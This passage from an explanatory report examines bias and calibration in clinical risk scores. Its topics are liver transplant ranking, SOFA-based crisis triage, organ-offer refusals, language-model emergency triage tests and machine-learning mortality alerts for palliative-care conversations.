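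The TBS already ranks patients mainly by predicted survival without a transplant, so ranking by need would be a smaller change than it sounds. Whether the score uses age could matter more. Suppose 100 older and 100 younger patients have identical blood results, and 100 livers become available. Without a transplant, 20% of the older patients and 10% of the younger ones will die within a year. If the score uses age, every liver goes to an older patient, and 10 younger patients die. If it ignores age, each group gets about half the livers, and about 10 older and 5 younger patients die.

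Ignoring age would therefore lead to five more deaths. But if each older patient who dies loses 11 years and each younger one loses 22, as in the earlier example, 220 years of life are lost under either rule. The proposal rules out only the unadjusted use of age, so other solutions remain possible. Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting better data or limiting the age mix of recipients, and they dislike the idea of removing age altogether.

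Quality of life is difficult to include fairly. According to the review, few validated tools exist for measuring it in these patients. If reported symptoms raise a patient's priority, patients and doctors will also have a reason to overstate them. That risk doesn't justify leaving severe itching or exhaustion out of the score, but the service would need a consistent way to assess them.

The calculator and the appeals process depend on each other. A patient who can't see their score can't tell whether someone entered the wrong blood result, and PSC Support considers access to the score necessary for any working appeal. Appeals also bring back discretion, as exception requests do in the US heart queue, so the UK service would need to publish how often appeals succeed and for whom.

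For now, doctors have discretion mainly over livers from donors after circulatory death. PSC Support calls this route a lifeline because doctors can use it to help patients whom the TBS disadvantages, and it wants the route to continue until a new system has proved fair. But patients who depend on it receive livers with a higher risk of failure, and their chances vary with local supply and the choices of local doctors.

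Manas (2025) announced in the December *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had served on the working group behind the 2022 revision and had co-written published criticism of how the score treated cancer and age. PSC Support had warned in September that the service had still not made some changes to the scheme that its advisers had agreed more than five years earlier. By July 2026 there was no public sign that the service had adopted the new proposals, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* page still described the TBS as the system in use.

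## Whether prediction errors fall more heavily on some patients

The first UK liver score underestimated the risk to people with liver cancer, even as deaths on the waiting list fell overall. A model can be accurate on average and still consistently overestimate or underestimate one group's risk. Developers can cause this by choosing an outcome that reflects one group's needs better than another's. Medical tests can cause it if their readings vary with patients' bodies. If doctors treated one group worse in the past, a model can also learn that pattern from the records.

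### Predicting cost instead of illness

The standard example concerns software that many US health systems used to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. This software, such as Optum's ImpactPro, predicts costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared one such tool's scores with the medical records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients.

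The software automatically selected patients whose scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care. Predicted costs therefore understated how sick Black patients were compared with White patients. If the cut-off had selected equally sick patients from both groups, the Black share of automatic selections would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

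The software did not use race as an input, so removing race could not have fixed the bias. When the researchers and the developer retrained the model to predict a mixture of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%.

### Tests that read differently in different bodies

Death is a better label than cost because hospitals record it in much the same way for everyone. But a model that predicts death can still make errors if the same input means different things for different patients.

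A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) examined readings between 92% and 96%, which would reassure most nurses. For 11.7% of these readings in Black patients and 3.6% in White patients, a blood sample taken at about the same time showed dangerously low oxygen, below 88%. A triage model that relied on the oximeter would place some Black patients too far down an emergency queue. The same error would move them up under a crisis plan that favours patients with less organ failure.

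MELD uses creatinine to assess the kidneys. Creatinine comes from muscle, and women have less muscle on average, so a woman can have a lower creatinine than a man whose kidneys work equally well. If his result is 1.5 mg/dl and hers is 1.2, the original MELD formula gives her about two points fewer, and she waits behind him for a liver although she is just as ill. MELD 3.0 gives women 1.33 extra points, which would close more than half of that gap. Because muscle varies widely among women, a flat bonus will be too small for some and too large for others.

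Doctors long estimated kidney function from creatinine with a formula that adjusted the result for Black patients. Miller and colleagues note that Black patients have higher creatinine on average than White patients with equivalent kidney function. To allow for this, an equation published in 2009 multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159. US candidates for a kidney can start building up waiting time when their estimated function falls to 20 or below. A patient recorded as White with an estimate of 18 therefore qualified, but a patient recorded as Black with the same blood results had an estimate of 20.9 and did not.

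The US transplant network banned the race adjustment in 2022, and in 2023 it began restoring waiting time to Black candidates who had lost it. The American Society of Transplantation called race an unreliable proxy for disease in its position statement *Racial Bias in Clinical Tools and Impact on Organ Transplantation*. The society has kept the statement only for historical reference since July 2025.

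The transplant network now adjusts for sex in its liver score and forbids adjusting for race in its kidney rules. Sex is a better guide to muscle than race is, which partly justifies the difference. But both adjustments apply a group average to an individual. Hospitals could reduce the need for either by measuring cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends much less on muscle.

### SOFA and the queue for ventilators

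SOFA uses creatinine without adjustment, and crisis plans give patients with higher scores lower priority. If Black patients' creatinine overstates their kidney failure, these plans will tend to rank them too low.

Miller and colleagues tested this on records of 111,885 intensive-care stays, including 16,688 by Black patients, at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The table shows how many patients died in hospital in each priority tier of a plan developed in Pennsylvania.

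| Priority tier | SOFA score | White patients who died | Black patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 0–5 | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 6–8 | 12.4% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 9–11 | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| 4 (lowest) | 12 or more | 50.1% | 47.7% |

Black patients died less often than White patients in the top two tiers, which held most of the patients. In the third tier they died more often, though that difference could be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for differences between hospitals, Black patients' odds of dying were 35% lower than White patients' in the top tier and 22% lower in the bottom tier.

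White patients more often had limits on their treatment, such as an order not to attempt resuscitation (9.7% of stays, compared with 5.6% for Black patients). That could have raised their death rate at a given score, but the gap remained when the researchers counted only patients receiving full treatment. The kidney part of SOFA seems to explain some of the gap. Black patients had 9% lower odds of dying than White patients with the same kidney points, but 9% higher odds than White patients with the same points for blood clotting.

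To estimate how many Black patients the plan would rank too low, Miller and colleagues raised the cut-offs for Black patients until eligible Black and White patients had the same death rate, which took two SOFA points. In a severe shortage, when only the top tier receives care, this change would make another 2,601 stays by Black patients eligible, or 15.6% of the total. In a mild shortage, it would add 379 stays, more than half of the 669 that the plan would exclude.

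The 15.6% is probably too high. Two groups can have the same average death rate among admitted patients even if the last patients admitted from each group have very different risks. The extra 2,601 stays all come from the second tier, where 10.9% of Black patients and 12.4% of White patients died. Moving Black patients with scores of 6 or 7 ahead of all White patients with those scores is a large correction for a gap of about 1.5 percentage points. A rule that admitted the patients at lowest risk, regardless of race, would move fewer people.

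Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises*, using data from 113,158 patients with sepsis or respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients. In a simulation based on actual deaths, 9.4% of Black patients were wrongly denied the highest priority. Leaving creatinine out of the score reduced the racial error.

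Ashana and colleagues also tested LAPS2, a more detailed score based on laboratory results. It ranked patients better than SOFA (AUC 0.76 versus 0.68), and its predicted risks were closer to the observed ones. But it also overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients. A hospital that replaced SOFA with LAPS2 would probably save more lives but not remove the bias.

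The AUC measures only how well a score ranks patients within each group, so it can't detect this kind of error. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* reports an AUC of 0.87 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients for APACHE IVa, another intensive-care score. Yet an earlier version of the same paper reports that APACHE IVa, SOFA and a third score all predicted too many deaths, especially for Black and Hispanic patients.

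Hospitals in one region scored patients during a COVID-19 surge in case they had to ration care. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* covers 498 of these patients and reports that Black patients were nearly twice as likely as other patients to be in the lowest priority group. Rationing would therefore have fallen more heavily on Black patients, but the difference in priority does not show whether their scores were inaccurate. If the Black patients in the study were less likely to survive, the score could be accurate, and the result would still trouble anyone who thinks poverty or poor earlier care had made them so ill.

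### Whether SOFA-2 fixes the problem

The developers of SOFA-2 validated the revised score on more than three million intensive-care admissions but did not report how it performed for different groups. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (Ellen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared its performance across groups in 64,015 patients at a Boston hospital. The AUC ranged from 0.74 for Asian patients to 0.79 for Black patients, and no group's differed significantly from that of White patients. Calibration was also fairly similar. The odds of death ranged from about 23% below the prediction for Hispanic patients to about 3% above it for Asian patients.

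This result is encouraging but weak evidence that the revision removed the bias. Ellen and colleagues did not run the old score on the same patients, so SOFA might also have shown little racial difference at the Boston hospital. SOFA-2 still uses creatinine, and staff can use a pulse oximeter reading when they have no arterial blood sample.

Missing data on race are a bigger problem. The hospital had no recorded race for 14.3% of patients, and 14.1% of that group died in intensive care, about twice the overall rate. They accounted for roughly 1,290 of the 4,596 deaths, or 28%. If a disproportionate number of the patients with no recorded race were Black, the figures for the remaining patients would make SOFA-2 look safer for Black patients than it is.

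SOFA-2 had a much clearer problem with age. Its AUC fell from 0.85 for patients under 45 to 0.72 for those aged 75 or over, and it predicted too many deaths among younger patients and too few among older ones. It was also less accurate at ranking patients who didn't speak English, with an AUC of 0.73 compared with 0.77 for English speakers. Ellen and colleagues suggest that language barriers may affect what staff record.

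### Organ offers that doctors refuse

A fair ranking can still lead to unequal care if people act on it unequally. When a US transplant centre receives an organ offer for a patient, a doctor often accepts or refuses it without asking the patient. *Lost in Transplantation* (Adam, Bermea and colleagues, 2024) examines these decisions for more than 160,000 candidates for a heart, liver or lung between 2010 and 2020.

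They counted only refusals that doctors attributed to the donor's age, size or organ quality, because the records don't fully cover other reasons, such as tissue type. After adjusting for the donor, the centre and the patient's condition, they found that the odds of acceptance were lower for Black candidates than for White candidates, by 7% for liver offers and 20% for lung offers. If doctors accepted 20% of offers for White candidates, they would accept about 19% of liver offers and 17% of lung offers for similar Black candidates. The gaps were wider in 2016–2020 than in earlier years.

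Before the researchers adjusted for patients' medical details, the gaps between candidates with the same allocation score were larger, at 17% for livers and 29% for lungs. The scores therefore missed some conditions, such as very high creatinine, that made Black candidates harder to match. The version of MELD used in those years counted any creatinine result above 4 mg/dl as 4, and 13% of Black candidates exceeded that limit, compared with 6% of White candidates. Doctors were less likely to accept a liver for someone with high creatinine, but results above the cap earned no extra points. MELD 3.0 lowers the cap to 3 mg/dl, so the change that helped women may hide more of this difference.

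The odds of a doctor accepting an organ were also 10% to 13% higher when the donor and candidate were of the same race. This puts Black candidates at a disadvantage when donors are scarce. In the heart data, 24% of candidates were Black, compared with 17% of donors.

Refusing an offer can be sensible if a better organ is likely to arrive soon. Adam and colleagues compared candidates whose doctors refused an organ with the next candidates in line, who received it. Among liver candidates, those whose doctors refused had a 74% higher rate of death. Most of the harm came from waiting, since 16% of them died or became too ill for a transplant before they could accept another liver. Those who received a later liver lived about as long as those who had accepted the first.

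None of this proves that individual doctors were prejudiced. Adam told MIT (2025) that conditions the researchers couldn't control for might be more common among Black patients. The evidence on hearts is mixed. Adam and colleagues did not find lower acceptance rates for Black candidates, although these candidates were more often at centres that refused many offers. Springer Medicine describes another study, of 14,890 heart candidates from 2018 to 2023, in which centres were less likely to accept an offer for Black patients than for White patients.

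Developers train new models on data that include these refusals, whatever their cause. Software trained on past decisions to predict which offers a centre will accept would predict fewer acceptances for Black candidates, and a service that used it to save time might send those candidates fewer offers. In the published version of the study, Adam and colleagues conclude that new allocation scores won't make transplantation fairer unless they account for the human decisions that follow.

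### One added detail in an emergency record

Language models process the words that staff use to describe patients, so their output can reflect staff attitudes as well as measurements. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas tested this with real records from emergency departments at Stanford and at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, but only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. They asked three language models which of the two should come first. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) identifies the models only as open-source.

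Given neutral clinical information, all three models did much better than chance at choosing the patient who would deteriorate. The researchers then added a single detail to that patient's record and asked the models again. They made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail, according to Alexander (2026) in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*.

| Detail added to the record | Effect on the models' choices |
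|---|---|
| Frequent emergency visits | Moved priority away from the patient who deteriorated in up to 9.4% of comparisons, with harm in every model and at both hospitals |
| Psychiatric emergencies in the past | Moved priority away in up to 9.5% of comparisons |
| Stigmatising instead of neutral wording | Did more harm in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points |
| Race, language or insurance | No consistent harm |

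The results for wording need careful interpretation because the paired phrases did not always mean the same thing. One pair contrasted opioid use disorder on maintenance therapy with heroin injected that day, which a nurse would rightly treat as different medical facts. Another contrasted an "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" with a patient who had made 17 visits in a year. The first phrase suggests illness, while the second might suggest that earlier visits had found nothing serious.

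The researchers also added the label only to patients who were known to have deteriorated, so this part of the test could not show when lowering a patient's priority would have been correct. If frequent visitors really are less likely to deteriorate than other patients, a model that lowered their priority would be wrong about some but right about others. Still, a patient who is about to get worse is not helped by the model being right about other frequent visitors. Triage staff also tend to take frequent visitors less seriously, so a nurse may not catch the model's mistake.

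The finding on race seems to contradict other tests. *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a study that gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient profiles. The models sometimes changed a patient's triage priority when only the social or demographic details differed. *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports an experiment in which teams of models assessed real emergency cases with and without the patient's race. In 57 of 60 runs, the teams rated Black patients as more urgent than otherwise identical patients. The other three runs showed no difference.

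The Mount Sinai researchers and those who tested the teams looked for any change in the decision, while Jarrett and colleagues looked for changes that lowered the priority of a patient who later deteriorated. A model that gave Black patients extra priority would fail the first kind of test but could pass the second. In a crowded department, that extra priority would also make other patients wait longer.

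A patient's sex can greatly affect a model's triage advice in a particular case. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described a patient with a persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea to three models, changing only the stated age and sex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 96.7% of the young men and 6.7% of the young women to an emergency department. The figures were 66.7% and 6.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 23.3% and 0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The difference disappeared at age 65.

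The models often diagnosed the young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain. For men, they still listed a tumour or other mass as a possible cause. The condition does mainly affect women of childbearing age, but the models answered as if the likeliest diagnosis ruled out the more dangerous ones. The result comes from one set of symptoms, with 30 answers for each combination of model, age and sex, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur across emergency care.

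### Why one score can't satisfy every test of fairness

Suppose a score puts 300 patients in one band and predicts that 40% of them will die even on a ventilator. The prediction is right on average, because 120 would die. But the 100 patients in group A have a 30% risk of death, while the 200 in group B have a 45% risk. A hospital that gives ventilators only to patients with a risk below 35% will exclude all 300, including 70 patients in group A who would have survived on a ventilator. Group A meets the hospital's standard but is excluded because the score averages its risk with group B's.

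Researchers could correct the error by finding a measurement that explains the difference. Suppose a new blood test divides the same 300 patients into those with a 60% risk and those with a 20% risk, and these risks are correct in both groups. The hospital now treats everyone with a 20% risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 60% risk, whom the rule excludes | 25 | 125 |
| Patients with a 20% risk, whom the rule treats | 75 | 75 |
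| Patients who would survive on a ventilator | 70 | 110 |
| Would-be survivors whom the rule excludes | 10 | 50 |
| Share of would-be survivors excluded | 14% | 45% |

The score is now calibrated for both groups, but a patient in group B who would have survived is about three times as likely to go without a ventilator as such a patient in the other group. Group B has more patients in the 60% band, where two in five would have lived.

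This conflict doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. Let p be the share of a group who would die, v the share of excluded patients who would die, and s the share of all those who would die whom the rule excludes. Then, as the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova pointed out in 2017:

Share of would-be survivors excluded = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

For group A this is 0.30/0.70 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.50, or 14%. For group B it is 0.45/0.55 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.83, or 45%. If v and s are the same in both groups but p differs, the share of survivors excluded must differ too. The groups can match on all these measures only if they have the same death rate or the predictions are perfect.

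The hospital could equalise the share of survivors excluded by treating about 86 of the 125 high-risk patients in group B. But it would still turn away all 25 patients in group A with the same 60% risk, and it would need many more ventilators or have to take them from patients with a better chance of survival. Anti-discrimination rules may also prevent a hospital from using different cut-offs for different races.

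Some researchers prefer a third test, based on whether each group receives its share of the resource. In *Paired Recipient-based Evaluation of Survival Prediction for Deceased Donor Kidney Transplants* (2026), researchers chose between two candidates for each kidney and checked how often the choice favoured each racial group. They argue that unequal allocation rates matter most for public acceptance. But a model can pass this test even if it chooses the wrong patients within each group. The test also conflicts with ranking by expected survival, because transplanted kidneys tend to fail sooner in Black recipients.

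Calibration within each group should come first when staff use a score to compare patients, because a 40% risk should mean the same thing whoever has it. But calibration can't make the allocation fair if one group is sicker because of poor housing or late treatment. Miller and colleagues discuss reserving part of the supply for people from disadvantaged areas and ranking patients separately within each part. A community can openly debate the size of such a reserve, which would be hard to do if the same choice were made by distorting risk estimates.

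### Correcting the model or removing its inputs

Deleting race from a model's inputs, a common proposal for making it fair, does not guarantee fairness. Neither SOFA nor the cost software included race, but both disadvantaged Black patients. Language models can also infer a patient's background from other details. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 such details, each with a favourable and an unfavourable description, and reports that the models discriminated based on them.

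Removing age from a triage score can make its racial errors worse. Many US states took age out of their crisis plans after advice from federal civil-rights officials. But Black patients in intensive care tend to be younger than White patients, and younger patients survive more often. In Miller and colleagues' data, the average age difference was almost eight years. A score that ignores age therefore tends to overestimate Black patients' risk of death.

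*Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the SOFA organ-failure score predicted deaths at different ages among 7,660 patients who needed life support during the pandemic. The researchers fitted their models on records from Chicago-area hospitals and tested them on records from hospitals around St. Louis. For patients under 40, the model based on SOFA alone predicted that 13% would die, but 5% did. For those over 80, it predicted 14%, but 31% died. Each additional decade of age raised the risk of death as much as an additional 2.6 SOFA points did.

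| St. Louis patients | Observed deaths | Predicted by SOFA | Predicted by SOFA and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 14.5% | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Black | 12.0% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Hispanic | 8.9% | 13.2% | 11.9% |

Adding age improved the predictions for all three groups, but for Black patients it closed only a small part of the gap. It raised the AUC from 0.54, little better than guessing, to 0.62. In the much smaller Montefiore data, age had not improved the ventilator rule. Hermsen and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they tested their score at other hospitals. But a plan that used the score would give less care to older people, and some would object to that however many lives it saved.

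Removing an input helps when that input is misleading. In a study by Ashana and colleagues, leaving creatinine out of SOFA reduced racial miscalibration, whereas leaving out age increases it. Only testing against patient outcomes can show which effect a removal has.

Supporters of ranking point out that people are biased too, and the evidence on organ offers supports them. They add that researchers can test a model by having it triage the same patient thousands of times with one detail changed, which would be impossible with a nurse. Once developers have found an error, they can correct it everywhere at once, as the cost software and MELD 3.0 show. But an error in a score also affects every hospital that uses it, and the United States ranked liver candidates for more than 20 years without a correction for women. The ability to correct a model is an advantage only if someone has the data and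 authority to make the correction, and a deadline for making it.

### The subgroup evidence to require

Ashour and colleagues call for checks of calibration and fairness in subgroups before hospitals use AI triage routinely. Their review's equity findings were projections based on assumptions, not measurements of what happened to patients.

Developers should show hospitals and transplant services the predicted and observed outcomes for each group near the cut-off, where an error changes who receives care. An average over all patients can hide such an error because most patients in intensive care have low scores, far from the cut-off. Developers should also report what share of would-be survivors in each group the rule would exclude. If these shares differ, officials should have to say whether the cause is a faulty prediction or a real difference in risk, because only a faulty prediction is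 a reason to change the score.

These checks need large samples. To estimate a death rate of about 30% to within five percentage points, researchers need about 320 patients from the group with scores in that range. Even in Miller and colleagues' large dataset, the lowest tier of Maryland's plan contained only 170 Black patients. Of these, 60.6% died, but the true rate could plausibly be from 53% to 68%. Hospitals will have to pool their data to study smaller groups, and if they still have too few patients, they should say that the score is untested for that group.

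Developers should also test combinations of characteristics, since Wong's results for women of all ages together would have understated the danger to young women. They should report results for patients of unknown race separately instead of dropping those patients. They should also check the label against another measure of need, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with chronic conditions, and check important inputs against a more reliable test in each group.

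Hospitals should repeat the paired test on a language model using their own records and their staff's wording, and again after each update. If several models work together, the test should cover their joint decision. Jarrett and colleagues found that bias varied from model to model, so a good result for one model is not a reason to trust another.

After launching the model, the hospital should track who receives care and record every override and refused offer. It should compare these results with the decisions staff made for similar patients without the model. If the model's errors are smaller on average but fall on a different group, people in that group still have a reason to object.

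## Predicting death and patients' wishes near the end of life

Some hospitals use predictions of death to remind clinicians to ask seriously ill patients what they want, or to offer them palliative care, which aims at comfort and quality of life and which patients can have alongside treatment for the disease itself. A mistake here should do far less harm than in triage, where a patient wrongly marked as dying may lose a ventilator. Predicting death is the most studied use of machine learning in palliative care, according to the review *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*.

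A second kind of model is meant for patients who can no longer communicate, and predicts which treatment they would choose. An accurate forecast of death isn't enough to predict this, because two people with a month to live may want opposite kinds of care.

### How a mortality alert works

*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (2020) cites studies in which cancer doctors identified fewer than half of their patients who would die within 6 to 12 months. Most people with cancer die without a recorded discussion of their goals. Manz, Parikh and colleagues, who wrote the paper, tested an alert meant to prompt such discussions at nine cancer clinics in the University of Pennsylvania Health System.

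Every Thursday, software uses the records of patients with appointments in the following week to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Each clinician can see a list of up to six patients with the highest risks, excluding anyone below 10%. On the morning of the appointment, a text message reminds the clinician to consider a "serious illness conversation", a structured talk about what the patient understands and wants. Clinicians can switch off the reminder for any patient, and they decide whether to have the conversation. A weekly email also shows them how their number of conversations compares with their colleagues'.

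A cut-off of 10% is low. By the end of the trial, 795 of the 2,261 patients above it had died (35%), compared with 622 of the other 18,245 (3.4%). Those 622 made up 44% of all deaths. A hospital couldn't defend withholding treatment based on such predictions. But a high-risk patient who survives usually loses little by having talked about the future, and a higher cut-off would miss more of the people who die.

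Hospitals also choose how far ahead to predict death. BJC HealthCare, a hospital group in St. Louis, predicts death within 30 days of admission, according to Healthcare Innovation's *How BJC HealthCare Got Better at Advanced Care Planning Discussions*. A short horizon identifies patients whose families may face decisions within a week, but leaves little time to reconsider chemotherapy.

### Conversations and chemotherapy in the Penn trial

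The Penn researchers used a stepped-wedge trial, in which every clinic eventually gets the intervention, starting at a randomly assigned time. All the clinics worked as usual for the first four weeks. Every four weeks after that, two more of the eight clinic groups started using the alerts, with the last two starting in week 17.

*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the results after 40 weeks, covering 20,506 patients and 41,021 appointments.

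| Outcome | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments with high-risk patients that led to a recorded conversation | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Appointments with other patients that led to one | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Patients who died and had had a recorded conversation | 19.5% | 31.4% |
| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
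| Enrolled in hospice before death | 59.6% | 60.6% |
| Died in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |

The rise in conversations is convincing. The differences in intensive care, hospice and deaths in hospital could all be due to chance.

The fall in late chemotherapy is uncertain. Only 24 of the 231 patients who died in the control group received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 72 of 957 in the intervention group. Without adjustment, the odds were 30% lower in the intervention group. Adjusting for clinic and time period raised the estimated reduction to 75%, so the result depends heavily on the adjustment. Among high-risk patients, the only ones the text messages were about, the share fell from 8.3% to 7.2%, which could be chance. From week 17 every clinic had alerts, so the later results have no comparison group from the same months. The last of those months included the start of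 the COVID-19 pandemic.

The trial also can't show how much the prediction contributed. Conversations roughly quadrupled with high-risk patients but also tripled with everyone else, probably because the weekly emails counted conversations with any patient. Pressure from seeing colleagues' figures may have caused much of the increase, while the model directed the effort towards people more likely to die.

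Prompts to doctors can change care even without a predictive model. *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* (Courtright, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 3,500 intensive-care stays by patients who had spent at least two days on a ventilator. In one group, doctors received a prompt in the electronic record to document whether they had offered comfort-focused treatment and, if not, why. Patients in that group had comfort-care orders earlier (3.6 days against 4.5), and more of them were discharged to hospice (10.9% against 7.3%). Length of stay and mortality did not change.

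Reminders also seem to have a limit. In a later Penn trial of 4,450 high-risk patients, Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (*Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, 2024) kept the text messages for all patients and tested adding the weekly comparison with colleagues, a short questionnaire to prepare patients for the conversation, or both. Within six months, only 14.1% of patients with both additions had a recorded conversation, compared with 11.5% with either one alone and 11.2% with neither.

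### Referrals at the Mayo Clinic and BJC

The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota designed its model to find hospital patients who need palliative care, whether or not they are about to die. In *Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling*, Wilson, Philpot and colleagues (2021) call death a substandard proxy for that need. Many people at risk of dying don't need a palliative care specialist, and many people in pain or distress could benefit from one years before death.

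Mayo's model instead predicts whether a patient will have a palliative care consultation. *Improving the delivery of palliative care through predictive modeling and healthcare informatics* reports that the model had an AUC of 0.91 in daily use and that its most influential inputs included earlier palliative care and the patient's hospital unit. Consultations are also an imperfect measure of who needs palliative care. If doctors on one ward rarely asked for it, the model could learn to give patients there low scores, however much they were suffering.

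Each weekday an operator checks the ranking and sends the top 12 patients to the palliative team, a number chosen to match the team's capacity. A team member reviews each case and, if they agree with the model, suggests a referral to the patient's own doctors. The model therefore helps to ration the specialists' time, but the operator and the team member can each reject a selection before the treating doctor hears of it.

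Wilson, Ramar and colleagues, in *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral*, tested the system in 12 nursing units at two hospitals from August 2019 to November 2020, again in a stepped-wedge trial. The rate of palliative consultations was 44% higher with the tool (confidence interval 11% to 92%). The odds of returning to hospital were 25% lower within 60 days and 28% lower within 90 days.

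The trial had 2,544 patients, but the researchers analysed only 1,717, and losing a third after randomisation can unbalance the groups. They describe the results on readmission as exploratory. The protocol listed readmission within 30 days as an outcome, but not within 60 or 90 days. Readmissions can also fall because more patients die at home or in a hospice, which may be what they wanted, so a fall doesn't necessarily mean that patients stayed well.

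In 2026 Mayo Clinic and the company Bayesian Health announced a product that grew out of this work, in which Mayo has a financial interest. Their announcement also credits the trial with better quality of life. However, the protocol planned no follow-up visits and no extra data collection from patients, so it is hard to see how the trial could have measured this.

BJC's programme is larger, but the evidence for it is weaker. *Improving End-of-Life Care through AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Saleska, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes its introduction in eight hospitals between December 2020 and the end of 2024. If a high-risk patient has no recorded discussion of goals, a staff member messages the patient's doctor to ask whether they will hold one or would like the palliative team to do it. More than 300 clinicians also had training that included practice with actors.

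Doctors answered 93% of the messages. When a patient had had no earlier discussion, 54% of the doctors who answered chose to hold the discussion themselves and 24% passed it to the palliative team. Recorded discussions rose from 1.2% of hospital stays in 2021 to 6.7% in 2024, and palliative consultations rose from 2.2% to 3.6%.

The study by Saleska and colleagues had no control group, and its first year fell during the pandemic. Nathan Moore, a BJC doctor and co-author of the study, told a conference that part of the rise in recorded planning came from standardising how staff document it. The model's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of the training and the extra palliative staff.

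BJC's mortality index, the number of deaths in hospital divided by the number expected from patients' conditions, fell from 0.92 to 0.62. Talking with patients about their goals doesn't cure them, so it is unlikely that a third of those who would have died recovered instead. Suppose a hospital expects 100 deaths and has 92. If 30 of those patients move to a hospice and die there instead, the index falls to 0.62 although nobody has lived longer. BJC did send more patients to hospice, but how much of its improvement came from this is unknown.

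The University of Missouri's health system had less success with a model that alerted staff when a patient's predicted risk of death passed 50%. *A Machine Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support System to Improve End-of-Life Care*, published in November 2025, compares the 16 weeks before the launch with the 43 weeks after it. Recording of advance directives, in which people set out the care they would want, had been falling steeply and improved immediately after the launch. Palliative consultations and orders not to attempt resuscitation didn't improve. The model ranked patients by risk much less accurately in use than in development, and the hospital withdrew it after 16 months.

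Patients may soon be able to get a survival forecast without a hospital's model. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) tested Survprompt, a method that uses general-purpose language models to estimate how long individual cancer patients will live. It requires no training data, and patients could use it through a chatbot. But the same question may get different answers each time, and the researchers did not test whether accuracy differed between demographic groups. Chatbot users might also read their forecast without a clinician present, whereas Penn's forecasts went to clinicians trained to discuss them.

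### More conversations or care that fits the patient

To find out whether care matches patients' wishes, researchers have to ask patients what they want, follow the care they get, and compare the two. The Penn, Mayo and BJC studies instead counted conversations, referrals and treatments, and considered fewer treatments near the end of life an improvement.

A drop in chemotherapy near death doesn't necessarily mean that care followed patients' wishes. In the second Penn trial, 1,166 high-risk patients answered the questionnaire, about half of those who were sent it, and 62% of them were willing to go through "everything" to potentially live longer. For some of them, stopping chemotherapy two weeks before death would have gone against their stated wishes. Others might have answered differently after hearing how little another round could do, which is the best argument for having the conversation.

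Manz and colleagues mention an earlier randomised trial of an intervention that mainly trained clinicians to use the conversation guide. The intervention eased patients' anxiety and depression, but the trial did not show that it made their care fit their goals any better.

Of the trials that used an algorithm, *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring what mattered to patients. The trial randomised 15 clinics in Tennessee, which had 562 eligible patients with advanced cancer. It selected patients with a points score based on national guidelines rather than with a machine-learning model. In one group of clinics, a nurse offered each selected patient a palliative care visit unless the doctor objected within 48 hours.

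Doctors objected for only about one patient in ten, and 63% of the remaining patients accepted. Within 12 weeks, 44% had seen a palliative specialist, compared with 8% in the other clinics. Among patients who died, 6.5% received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1% in the other clinics. Yet after 24 weeks, patients reported no better quality of life and felt no more heard and understood by clinicians. Only 78 patients answered the follow-up questions, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

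### The allegations against HCA

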